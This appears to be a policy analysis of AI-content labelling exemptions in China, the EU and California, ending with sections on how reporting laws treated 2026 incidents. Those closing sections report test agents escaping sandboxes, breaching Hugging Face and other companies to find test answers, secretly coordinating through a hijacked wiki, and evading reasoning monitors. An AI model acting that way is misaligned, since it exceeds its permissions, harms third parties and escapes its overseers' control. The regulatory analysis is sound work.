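Suppose the flood clip causes a panic. The police can read its metadata to learn which AI company made it and find the clip's number. If the company's logs link that number to a customer, the police can find the film-maker.

Lawmakers seem to have written Article 9 on the theory that harm comes from realistic content that reaches the public and that nobody can trace. On that theory, content needs no visible mark until it is published, as long as the authorities can identify and punish the user. This would explain why Article 9 waives the explicit label, which warns viewers, but keeps the implicit one, which helps investigators.

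The change from draft to final text supports this. According to Conventus Law's summary, the 2024 draft required companies to keep "relevant logs", while the final version specifies that these include information about the recipient. Drafters who only wanted to please AI companies would have had little reason to add that. The six-month period is less informative, because China's Cybersecurity Law already required network operators to keep logs for that long.

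Officials' explanations partly fit the theory. When the CAC published the Measures, one of its officials told reporters that the rules should make clear which content is generated, who generated it and where it came from. The last two aims are about tracing. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who has described how the rules were drafted, similarly wrote that they should limit false and harmful information without spoiling the user's experience, and make further tracing possible.

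But the CAC's official said Article 9 itself was meant to allow for practical uses of AI content and to respond to "societal and industry needs". The official added that users must declare and label the content before releasing it to the public. So the permission probably exists to help industry, though the concern about traceability better explains its conditions.

Yu Yonghe, head of the CAC's technology bureau for network management, gave a fuller account in February 2026, translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. He also stressed tracing, but he acknowledged that regulators had limited it to save platforms money. A record of every platform that had carried a video would make tracing easier, he wrote, but the metadata only has to identify the latest one. Digital watermarks, which are hidden in the content and harder to remove than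 metadata, are optional. Platforms also do not need the ability to detect AI content. They can combine users' declarations with whatever traces they notice.

These choices suggest that regulators did not consider untraceable content too dangerous to tolerate. If they had, they would probably have required watermarks, at least from the largest companies. They seem to have wanted as much tracing as they could get at little expense.

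The police can also trace people without these labels. On 10 March 2025, someone used an AI app to write a false story that a celebrity had gambled away a fortune, and it spread widely. Four days later, the police announced that they had identified the author, who received eight days' detention. The Labelling Measures took effect only that September. The case shows that the authorities already held users responsible for what they made with AI. It also suggests that Article 9's logs may add little when the police can find the person who posted something.

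### Control, fraud and industry

Three other readings of the rules compete with this theory or overlap with it.

**Control of information.** The Deep Synthesis Provisions, 国家互联网信息办公室's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), list promoting "socialist core values" as their first aim, followed by national security and the public interest. Article 12 of the Labelling Measures tells companies to share labelling information to help fight illegal activity, which in China can include political speech. A government that wanted to control speech could have written Article 9 much as it stands, because it would value a record of who had received unlabelled content and might care less whether viewers saw a mark.

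The stated aims became milder. China Daily (2024) reported that the draft Labelling Measures were meant to protect national security and public interests. The final text begins with the healthy development of AI and does not list national security among its aims. This is weak evidence of a change of mind, since Yu still wrote in 2026 that the abuse of AI threatened social stability and national security.

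**Protection from fraud.** OCPL traces the concern about deception through Chinese labelling rules back to 2019, and actual cases support it. Videos imitating the voice of Lei Jun, the head of the electronics company Xiaomi, got more than 120 million views during a holiday in 2024. After an earthquake in Tibet in January 2025, many people shared an AI-generated picture of a child trapped under rubble. Conventus Law mentions criminals who used face swapping to forge indecent photos for blackmail.

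Explicit labels address this concern well because they warn potential victims. Article 9 is less suitable because a blackmailer can ask for an unlabelled picture, accept the agreement and send the picture privately to the victim, so that no platform adds a notice. The logs might help the police afterwards, but they would not warn the victim. Lawmakers worried mainly about fraud might have limited Article 9 to professional users or excluded faces and voices from it.

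Reading the exemption as support for industry explains the permission to leave off labels, the optional watermarks and the six months that companies had to prepare. It also fits how companies use Article 9. According to OCPL, ByteDance's Dreamina puts a watermark on free users' videos but not on paying subscribers' videos. The Measures neither require nor forbid this. Charging for unmarked videos turns a rule about responsibility into a product feature, though payment may make a user easier to identify.

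### What regulators have punished

The published cases show that regulators care about visible labels as well as tracing. On 28 April 2026, the CAC announced action against three ByteDance products, including Dreamina and the video editor known abroad as CapCut, for failing to label AI content effectively. Reuters reported that the authorities had warned and penalised those responsible, without giving details. It is unclear whether the action was related to Dreamina's paid tier.

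In September, the CAC described a company in Sichuan whose small app inside WeChat generated text and images. HexCode reports that the app had neither explicit nor implicit labels and that the files it exported had no visible labels. The company had also skipped its security assessment, and the CAC ordered the app offline.

Other cases fit the control reading better. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that a national campaign had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against over 49,000 accounts. Many of the examples involved deception, such as fake disaster scenes and imitations of public figures. But the CAC's own notice, in 新华网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), begins with accounts that used AI to rewrite classic novels such as *Journey to the West* and subvert their main characters. Few viewers would mistake those videos for real events,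 and a label would not have addressed the CAC's objection.

The tagging rules for short videos also cover much more than AI-generated content. 崔 (2026), in *短视频内容标注不规范？*, reports that platforms removed about 241,000 videos in roughly two months for breaking these rules. The published cases were staged scenes, such as a "single father" delivering food with his child. The CAC objected that some exploited viewers' sympathy and others inflamed social anxiety. Regulators were therefore worried about misleading content that stirs up the public, whether or not AI made it.

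It is harder to judge how well the labels work. Yu reported that major AI services had labelled more than 150 billion pieces of content by early 2026 and that large platforms had added notices to more than 220 million. These figures don't measure how much deception the labels prevented. In a survey Yu cited, 60 per cent of respondents thought the labels helped them recognise AI content. In June 2026, OCPL's researcher still found many clearly AI-generated videos without labels on WeChat and Rednote, and people can buy label-removal tools on the shopping site Taobao.

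The evidence supports the view that Article 9's conditions are meant to keep users traceable, but it cannot show why officials wanted to trace them, because both censors and fraud investigators need to know who made a piece of content.

### Models that nobody has released

The labelling rules do not cover a model that only its developer uses, but newer rules may. In April 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other agencies issued trial measures on the ethics review of AI, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. The measures apply to research and development that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, health, the environment or sustainable development. The EU AI Act mostly exempts research until release.

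The person in charge of such a project must apply to an ethics committee, usually the organisation's own. The application must describe the algorithms, the data, the expected uses and a plan for emergencies. The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or reject it. It generally reviews approved projects at least once a year.

Three kinds of development also need a second review by outside experts:

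- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise people
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health

Under Article 26, a project may not need the experts' review if it already has to go through registration or approval under the rules on deep synthesis, recommendation algorithms or generative AI, and that process also checks ethics. A company that plans to release a chatbot might therefore skip the experts' review, while one that doesn't plan to release a similar model might still need it.

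These measures come closest to addressing loss of control. Under Article 15, the committee must consider whether a system can cope with extreme situations, whether users can "control, guide, and intervene in" its basic operation, and whether there are plans for monitoring and emergencies. Someone worried about alignment risks would want all of these checks. But unlike the American frontier laws, the article does not mention models that deceive their developers or evade their monitoring.

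Officials have mostly described other dangers. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) names algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence as the risks that made the reviews necessary. CSET's translation of the earlier draft, *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, describes the purpose as protecting human lives and the social order led by the Communist Party. The drafters may therefore have meant the question about control to address ordinary reliability, such as whether a driver can take over from a self-driving car.

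China has discussed loss of control more directly in guidance. The non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, named it as a risk. Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, reports that version 3.0 followed in September 2026 and covers AI agents and open-source models.

Article 9 is also hard to apply to agents, because it relies on a person to ask for a video and decide what to do with it. If an agent requests an unlabelled clip and posts it without being told to, the person who accepted the user agreement may not know that the clip exists. The police could still use the logs to find that person, but punishing the person would do little to control the agent. Yu wrote that the CAC would prepare labelling guidelines for agents.

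An unreleased model that deceives its developers would get even less outside attention. Under the ethics measures, the project's leader must tell the committee about any change in the risks, and the committee can suspend the work. If a project needs the experts' review, the organisation must also register it and report on it every year. The measures set no separate deadline for telling the government that a model has escaped its developers' control.

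## Satire, editing and police exceptions in EU and US rules on synthetic media

In China, a company may leave the visible label off an AI-generated video if an identifiable customer accepts responsibility for it. EU and American lawmakers more often base exemptions on the content, and apply lighter rules to jokes, retouched photographs and works of fiction.

The EU's rules are in Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) notes that the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules but did not change the substance of these duties. The Omnibus did give companies whose generators were already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

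Under Article 50, the provider of a chatbot must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, and the provider of a generator must mark its output so that machines can detect that it is AI-generated. Deployers must tell people when they use AI to read their emotions or categorise them biometrically. They must also disclose deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest. A deepfake is an image, recording or video that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic.

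The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announces a voluntary code with practical steps for meeting the marking and labelling duties. Independent experts drew up the code, according to Munch's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Under the amended text in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, the Commission must assess whether following the code is enough to comply, and can set common rules if it is not. Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) describes the risks as deception and a loss of trust in public information. The exceptions to Article 50 therefore suggest where lawmakers thought deception was unlikely, or worth allowing.

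### What each EU exception assumes

A chatbot does not have to identify itself as AI if this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The exception rests on the assumption that people who know they are talking to a machine will not mistake it for a human, which is the harm the duty addresses. This leaves out people who know it is a machine and still follow its bad advice or grow attached to it. But the wording closely resembles the "average consumer" test in EU consumer law, so drafters may have borrowed it without considering those harms.

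Generators need not mark their output if they only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the material or its meaning. The exemption covers a tool that brightens a photograph of a demonstration but not one that adds ten thousand people to the crowd. Lawmakers seem to have assumed that an edit deceives nobody if it preserves the meaning. Practicality is another plausible explanation, because phones and word processors make so many small corrections with AI that marks would soon be everywhere and tell people little. But practicality alone would not explain why the test mentions meaning. Cutting the word "not" from a recorded speech is a tiny edit, but it would probably not be exempt because it changes what the speaker said.

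All four duties have an exception for uses that the law authorises for fighting crime. Police could run a chatbot that poses as a thirteen-year-old to catch an abuser. Lawmakers must have known that this deceives the suspect, since that is its purpose, and thought the aim justified the harm, as with the police exceptions to the ban on live face recognition. The chatbot exception does not cover systems that the public can use to report crimes, so someone who reports a burglary must still be told that a machine is answering. Lawmakers would have had little reason to add that condition if they only wanted to please the police, which suggests they accepted deceiving suspects but not victims and witnesses.

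Article 50 relaxes the disclosure duty for "evidently" artistic, satirical or fictional works. The deployer must still disclose that the work contains a deepfake, but may do so in a way that does not spoil it. A film-maker, for example, might put the notice in the credits. Lawmakers apparently assumed that most viewers would recognise such works as fiction, but that some might not.

AI-generated text on public matters needs no disclosure if it has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. The exception rests on the assumption that harm comes from falsehoods that nobody checks or takes responsibility for. But an editor who trusts the software too much may still miss a falsehood, and publishers have a commercial interest in avoiding a label that might put readers off. The exception doesn't cover pictures or sound. A newspaper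 that prints a deepfake photograph must disclose it even if its editors approved it, which suggests lawmakers thought a false image could mislead readers despite editorial responsibility.

### California's AI Transparency Act

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as Article 50. Less than two months later, lawmakers amended it with SB 1000, which has been in force since 30 September 2026 (text reproduced in CalMatters, 2026).

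The Act requires AI-generated images, video and audio, but not text, to carry a hidden disclosure identifying the company, the system and the time of creation. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains in *SB 942* (2024), its analysis of the original bill, that it was much less clear how to watermark text than pictures. Technical difficulty therefore explains this gap better than a belief that false text is harmless.

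The original Act covered only generators with more than one million monthly visitors or users. This makes sense if harm grows with a tool's number of users, but a clip from an obscure program can reach millions once others share it. SB 1000 removed the threshold. TechNet, a technology trade group that had opposed the 2024 bill, supported the new one if it was amended, and the committee does not mention restoring the threshold among the group's requests. Large companies would have had little reason to defend an exemption that spared only their smaller rivals. Lawmakers gave up the threshold so quickly that they probably never firmly believed the danger lay in widely used tools.

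The original Act also excluded services that provided exclusively "non-user-generated" video games, television, streaming, films or interactive experiences. Audiences expect these to be fiction, and the condition suggests that lawmakers saw more danger in tools that let users make their own content. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026) says the exclusion was meant to address the video game industry's concerns. The bill's author, Senator Josh Becker, tried to limit it to games that could not produce highly realistic content, then dropped the idea after negotiating with the industry and the committee.

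Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the final law kept the exclusion for games and removed it for everything else. Games probably kept their exclusion because of bargaining, since a game can look as realistic as a film. The abandoned proposal is therefore better evidence than the final law of what worried the proposal's author.

SB 1000 added an exemption for assistive technology, such as voice tools for people who cannot speak. Disability Rights California had objected that a label would treat a disabled person's own words as synthetic and might reveal the disability. The bill's author first resisted an outright exemption, fearing that others would abuse it. The final law exempts these systems only until 2029 and sets a penalty of $50,000 for falsely claiming to qualify, ten times the ordinary one. The exemption matches lawmakers' beliefs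 about harm unusually well, because they had recognised that a label can itself mislead and hurt people, and the penalty addresses the risk of abuse.

California also lists the edits that need no disclosure, including cropping, sharpening and changes of colour. The list is easier to apply than the EU's test of whether an edit changes meaning, but it fits less well with the theory that the harm is deception, because cropping a photograph of a fight can hide who threw the first punch.

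SB 1000 also dropped the duty to offer users a visible label. Becker argued that visible labels could mislead people into assuming that anything unlabelled was authentic. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, an advocacy group, objected that visible labels remain the easiest way for people to learn where content came from.

### Election deepfakes in court

California passed two further laws in 2024 to protect elections. AB 2839 restricted the distribution of "materially deceptive" election content, while AB 2655 required large platforms to remove or label such content. Both had special provisions for satire and for news organisations or broadcasters. The courts have blocked both laws.

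The main ruling on AB 2839 is *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, sued along with the satirical site The Babylon Bee and a blogger. Judge John Mendez temporarily blocked the law in October 2024 and struck it down on 29 August 2025.

Mendez accepted that deepfakes threaten elections and that California has a compelling interest in regulating them. The law failed because it restricted far more speech than necessary. He suggested that a state could limit such a law to false statements about when and how to vote, or to speech that actually intimidates voters. He also found the law unconstitutionally vague.

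The exceptions weakened the state's case. Candidates could post deepfakes of themselves, and broadcasters could air deceptive content, if they added a disclaimer. Other speakers had no such general permission, which the court treated as discrimination between speakers. It also objected that the law punished fakes likely to harm a candidate but not fakes that helped one. In its summary, the court said the parts of the law that might have survived on their own were underinclusive because they left out too much of the supposed harm.

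California relied on the satire exception in its defence, but satire too had to carry a disclaimer, in letters so large they could fill the screen. Mendez wrote that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke". The state also argued that the law did not cover parody because parody does not pretend to be authentic. This argument was hard to maintain because the state had already told the court that a voter might have believed Kohls's parody of Kamala Harris was real.

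The exceptions in AB 2655 did not affect the outcome. The Washington Times (2025) reports that Mendez struck it down under Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. He declined to rule on the free speech arguments, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. California appealed, and Liberty Justice Center's *Rob Bonta Vows to Protect Californians From Thinking Satire is Real* (2026) describes a brief filed in the appeal in March 2026. In June 2026, the Assembly committee still described both laws as blocked.

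### Belief or constitutional limit

US legislators may exempt satire only because a court might otherwise strike down the whole law, however dangerous they think satire is. The First Amendment constrains them here as the EU's limited powers constrained lawmakers in the military exclusion.

Conditions on an exemption reveal more about lawmakers' theories of harm when they go beyond what the Constitution requires. Kohls's lawyers say in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* that the legislature removed a plain exception for satire from AB 2839 before passing it. Lawmakers who only wanted the law to survive in court would probably have kept the exception. Making satirists add a disclaimer was legally riskier, which suggests lawmakers believed that voters might take a joke seriously, or that forgers would call their work satire to escape the law.

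The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects free expression and the arts, also limited European lawmakers, but they evidently thought it allowed them to require a discreet notice on satire. Because they had more choice than US lawmakers, their exception is somewhat better evidence of what they believed.

### A joke that loses its caption

Suppose a professional comedian uses a public AI generator to make a realistic video of a finance minister feeding banknotes to ducks. She posts it on a large platform with the caption "AI parody". A stranger copies the video and reposts it with the caption "Leaked".

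| Who | EU, Article 50 | California, AI Transparency Act | China, Labelling Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company behind the generator | Machine-readable mark | Hidden disclosure | Hidden label, plus a visible one unless the comedian asks for a copy without it |
| Comedian | Disclosure that does not spoil the joke | No duty | Declare and label the video |
| Stranger | No duty | No duty | Declare and label the video |
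| Platform | No duty | From 2027, detect the hidden data and show users what it says | Check for AI content and add a notice |

In the EU, the comedian's caption is probably enough disclosure under Article 50. The stranger did not use an AI system, so is not a deployer and does not have to disclose anything. The comedian would not have to either if she had made the video as a hobby, because personal use does not make someone a deployer. The satire exception relies on context, which the stranger removed. The machine-readable mark may survive, but Article 50 doesn't require the platform to look for it. However, under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms may have to mark deepfakes prominently as one of their measures against serious risks.

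California puts the duty on companies. Under the law reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), from 1 January 2027 platforms with more than two million monthly users must tell people when hidden data identifies content as AI-generated. They also may not knowingly remove that data, so the second post should carry a notice too. But if the stranger recorded the video from a screen, the data may be gone, and the platform would have nothing to show. The comedian has no duty now that the court has struck down AB 2839. A third election law, AB 2355, still requires disclosures on AI-altered campaign material, but it would apply only if a campaign had made the video.

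Only the Chinese rules require the stranger to declare the video. They also forbid people from maliciously removing labels. In practice, Chinese censors would probably delete a video that mocked a minister, whatever its label.

In July 2024, Elon Musk shared Kohls's parody of Harris, in which a cloned voice called her a "diversity hire", and acknowledged only two days later that it was satire. A law that exempts evident satire has to specify when the satire must be evident, and neither the maker nor the regulator controls what happens after that.

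The EU and the American states mostly exempt types of expression, such as satire, games or minor edits, on the theory that these are unlikely to deceive, or deserve protection even if they do. China's Article 9 instead depends on whether someone can be held responsible, and applies equally to jokes and forgeries. The EU's exception for edited text also requires someone to be accountable, but that person is an editor who takes responsibility before publication, while Article 9 helps the authorities find a user afterwards.

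### When an agent publishes

These exceptions have little to do with the risks of misaligned AI. They concern what audiences believe about content, but a model that deceives its developers may never publish anything. California's Act does not cover generators that the public cannot use.

The exception is an AI agent that publishes content itself. Suppose a company tells an agent to promote a product, and the agent decides on its own to post a fake video of a rival's chief executive. The company is using the agent, so it probably has to make the disclosure required by Article 50, but it may not know that the video exists. The same problem arises under China's Article 9. If the agent had instead posted an article that no human had reviewed or controlled, the company could not rely on the exception for edited text. An agent might also remove a video's mark because marked videos attract fewer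 viewers.

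## Whether the AI incidents of 2026 fell inside the exemptions

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without being told to. The test was internal, and OpenAI had never meant to release the model that did most of the damage. The EU AI Act exempts much work of this kind. California's frontier law covers it but requires reports of only some incidents.

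OpenAI (2026) explains that the test measured how well models could carry out cyberattacks. Its researchers turned off the filters that normally block high-risk cyber activity so they could find the limit of the models' abilities. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, a released product, and a research prototype. They were supposed to work without internet access, but they got online, inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, and broke in to look for them.

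The damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the models the company hosts for the public. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents got into the systems of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and into a user's account on another service.

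The Hugging Face incident was a clear case of alignment-relevant risk. OpenAI's fuller account in August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), called the models' actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks. Some agents noted in their reasoning that attacking an outside company was probably unauthorised but continued anyway, while others refused to take part. Those that continued did so partly because they misunderstood how OpenAI would grade them, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

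### The breach under state law

Of the three state frontier laws, California's mattered most in July, because New York's does not take effect until 2027. California's law does not exempt unreleased models. OpenAI describes the prototype as comparable in scale to Sol, so if Sol was trained with enough computation to count as a frontier model, the prototype probably was too. It is harder to tell whether the breach was a critical safety incident, which OpenAI would have had to report.

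Nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion, which rules out three of the four categories and leaves only deception of the developer. Within weeks of the breach, Arnold and Llerena examined each element of that category and concluded that the law arguably did not require a report. OpenAI's August account changes that analysis somewhat.

| What the law requires | Arnold and Llerena's reading in July | What emerged in August |
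|---|---|---|
| Deceptive techniques used against the developer to subvert its controls | Arguable: the models got around restrictions and used stolen information, but may just have tried every available means | Agents communicated through channels that OpenAI had not authorised, but some wrote openly about what they were doing |
| Behaviour outside an evaluation designed to elicit it | Arguably met: the test was for hacking in a closed environment, not for attacks on a real company | Agents had already got around restrictions during training runs in May |
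| Materially increased catastrophic risk | The hardest to meet: little financial harm and no injuries | OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" about loss of control |

The last element now looks easier to meet. If a company publicly describes an incident as evidence that agents can take dangerous actions nobody directed, it would struggle to convince California that the incident showed no increase in catastrophic risk.

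Deception may now be the weaker element. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank cep, describes a conference talk in which two OpenAI employees reconstructed the breach. In that account, concealment was not the main problem. The agents sometimes acknowledged in their written reasoning that their actions were illegitimate, but OpenAI had no reliable way to find such passages among millions of others. An agent that writes its plan where its developer could read it is hard to accuse of deception, even if nobody reads it. So Arnold and Llerena's conclusion still seems right, though for a different reason.

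A mandatory report might not have told California much anyway, since the law requires little more than a date and a short description. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would need to know, such as how hard it was to escape, how the models' safeguards differed from those in public products, and whether OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before. OpenAI answered many of these questions in its August account, but it published that account voluntarily. A month earlier, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) had quoted Helen Toner, who heads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, asking for "far more details".

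### The breach under EU law

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, a company whose general-purpose model has systemic risk must tell the AI Office about serious incidents "without undue delay". The duty already applied in July, though the Commission could not yet enforce it. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
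- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

None of these clearly covers the breach. It is hard to call Hugging Face critical infrastructure, and it stopped the intrusion. If the agents had taken personal data, OpenAI might have breached data protection rules, but the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) reports that they stole no customer data. Harm to property probably fits best, if a court would count copied data and compromised servers as property and consider the harm serious.

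The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI has signed in full, supports a wider reading. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Code gives signatories five days to report cybersecurity breaches and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Because the Code lists cybersecurity breaches separately, a signatory can hardly argue that a break-in is too minor to report just because nobody can quantify the harm.

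Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) on reporting serious incidents is less helpful, because it deals with high-risk systems and expressly does not cover Article 55. It aims to match the OECD's framework where possible. The OECD's incident monitor classed the breach as an AI incident because it disrupted Hugging Face's infrastructure, but an AI tool wrote that classification, and the OECD's threshold for an "incident" is lower than for a "serious incident".

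Commentators disagree about whether the Act applied. Küsters thinks the breach probably falls outside the reporting rules, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before release and Article 55 concerns models already on the market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI did have to report the breach, but that the duty may not cover future incidents.

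Küsters's argument works for the prototype but not for Sol, which was already on sale and so was not being tested before release. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, points out that Sol was available in Europe and that its provider therefore had reporting duties. OpenAI could reply that it tested Sol with fewer safeguards than the public version had, and that the prototype did most of the damage. But Sol's part was not trivial, because its agents reproduced one of the attacks and copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. OpenAI would have had a much stronger case for not reporting if the prototype had acted alone.

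A regulator might also argue that the test stopped being exempt when the models reached real systems, because Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this rule applies to a model that escapes. The argument seems weak, because the Act defines real-world testing partly by its aim of gathering data outside a laboratory or simulation, and OpenAI was trying to keep its test inside one. But rejecting the argument would oddly mean that a company needs approval before it deliberately tests a high-risk system on the public, yet might owe nothing under the same rules if its poorly contained model attacks the public by accident.

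OpenAI did tell the AI Office. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes an official who said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission before going public. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI thought it was required to report, because reporting was a precaution with little downside. The Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes.

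The Commission's AI Office has since judged the documents both companies volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The requests cover security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says the cases raise the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. The Commission was still questioning the two companies in late November, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

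### Other cases from 2026

The Hugging Face breach was the most serious of several incidents at OpenAI. In September, researchers reported that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki that spring and used it to pass messages to one another. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports about 17,000 posts on a site that had received about twenty edits in the previous decade. OpenAI called this misalignment and acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode.

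A week later, independent researchers reported that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, in May. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the researchers accused the agents of trying to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that it could not confirm the accusation and that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information.

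OpenAI also found problems during ordinary work. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published the day before it disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, describes how the company gave some staff a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's tests had not caught, and the company paused access to it.

Other developers had similar incidents. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued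 their tasks recklessly. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

| Case | Stage | EU exemption that might apply | Was a regulator told? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | Cybersecurity test | Testing before release, for the prototype | Yes, the AI Office |
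| OpenAI: German wiki | Unclear | Testing before release, if the models were unreleased | Yes, the Commission, on an undisclosed date |
| OpenAI: RubyGems | Unclear | Testing before release, if the models were unreleased | No formal report, but the AI Office is in contact with OpenAI |
| OpenAI: model for long tasks | Limited use by staff | Purely internal processes | Unclear |
| Anthropic: four break-ins | Cybersecurity tests | Testing before release, for any unreleased model | The Commission heard about the first cases before the public did |
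| Meta: one company | Test | Testing before release, if the model was unreleased | Unclear |
| Google: three companies | Test | Testing before release, if the model was unreleased | Unclear |

News reports conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki takeover. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not, but Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says* had already quoted a Commission spokesperson confirming that a report had arrived. The Commission is the more reliable source on what it received. Its spokesperson would not say when OpenAI sent the report. The timing matters because the law requires a report "without undue delay" and the agents had taken over the wiki months earlier.

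The table is also incomplete. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) mentions a tracker of OpenAI's rogue agents that lists access to a Medicare portal. OpenAI has acknowledged that its models got into a few accounts on outside services during other evaluations.

### Outside the law, or below the reporting bar

An incident can escape scrutiny because the law does not cover the model or activity, or because it does but the incident is not serious enough to report. The two problems need different remedies. California's law already covers unreleased frontier models, so lawmakers there could make incidents like the Hugging Face breach reportable just by dropping the injury requirement from the loss-of-control category. The EU would have to settle what Article 2(8) exempts.

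Even if the EU repealed Article 2(8) and applied Article 55 to every model, released or not, OpenAI could still argue in a case like the wiki that its agents had harmed nobody's health, rights or property by posting on an abandoned website. The Next Web points out that misbehaviour without consequences has no obvious reporting deadline. Yet the wiki showed that agents meant to work separately had found a way to cooperate, and agents cooperated again in the attack on Hugging Face. A regulator who knew about the wiki in the spring would have had a useful warning.

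The OECD's term for events like this is "serious AI hazard", which means an event that could plausibly lead to a serious incident, whether or not it has done any harm yet. Neither Article 55 nor California's loss-of-control category uses this test. Both fit a theory that harm is what should be reported and that loss of control matters only as a cause of harm.

Developers also cannot report what they have not noticed or understood. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages and gaining forbidden internet access, but the people who handled a related security incident in July did not know how significant those observations were. Axios reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June and that on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face breach until 20 July. By then, Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and published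 a notice. It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Every deadline in the reporting laws depends on when the developer is considered to have learned of the incident. If the Code's five days began on 20 July, OpenAI easily met the deadline, since it told the Commission before its announcement on 21 July. If they began when a team first saw agents getting online without permission, OpenAI was nearly two months late. California's fifteen days raise the same question because they start when the developer discovers an incident, which gives a developer with poor monitoring more time than one that notices problems quickly.

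### Whether misbehaviour clusters in exempted uses

None of the incidents in the table is known to have begun with a customer. At least four of the seven rows involve tests, and another involves use by a developer's own staff. This suggests that alignment-relevant risk is concentrated where the EU AI Act applies least, or least clearly. If so, lawmakers who thought AI does harm only after release were wrong about this kind of risk.

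OpenAI's investigation offers some evidence of a cause. After the breach, the company measured how often a model would compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public version of ChatGPT. OpenAI had also not run its monitoring of agents' reasoning on these evaluations, though it believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The same model can apparently be much more dangerous inside the company than outside it, because the company has removed the protections it gives customers. These are OpenAI's own measurements on one kind of task, but they are evidence against the idea that the danger begins at release.

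The test probably provoked some of the behaviour. It contained 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the breach. Few customers give an agent an apparently impossible hacking problem and let it keep trying for days. A test of hacking ability is supposed to elicit hacking, so we should expect most known cases of AI hacking to come from such tests.

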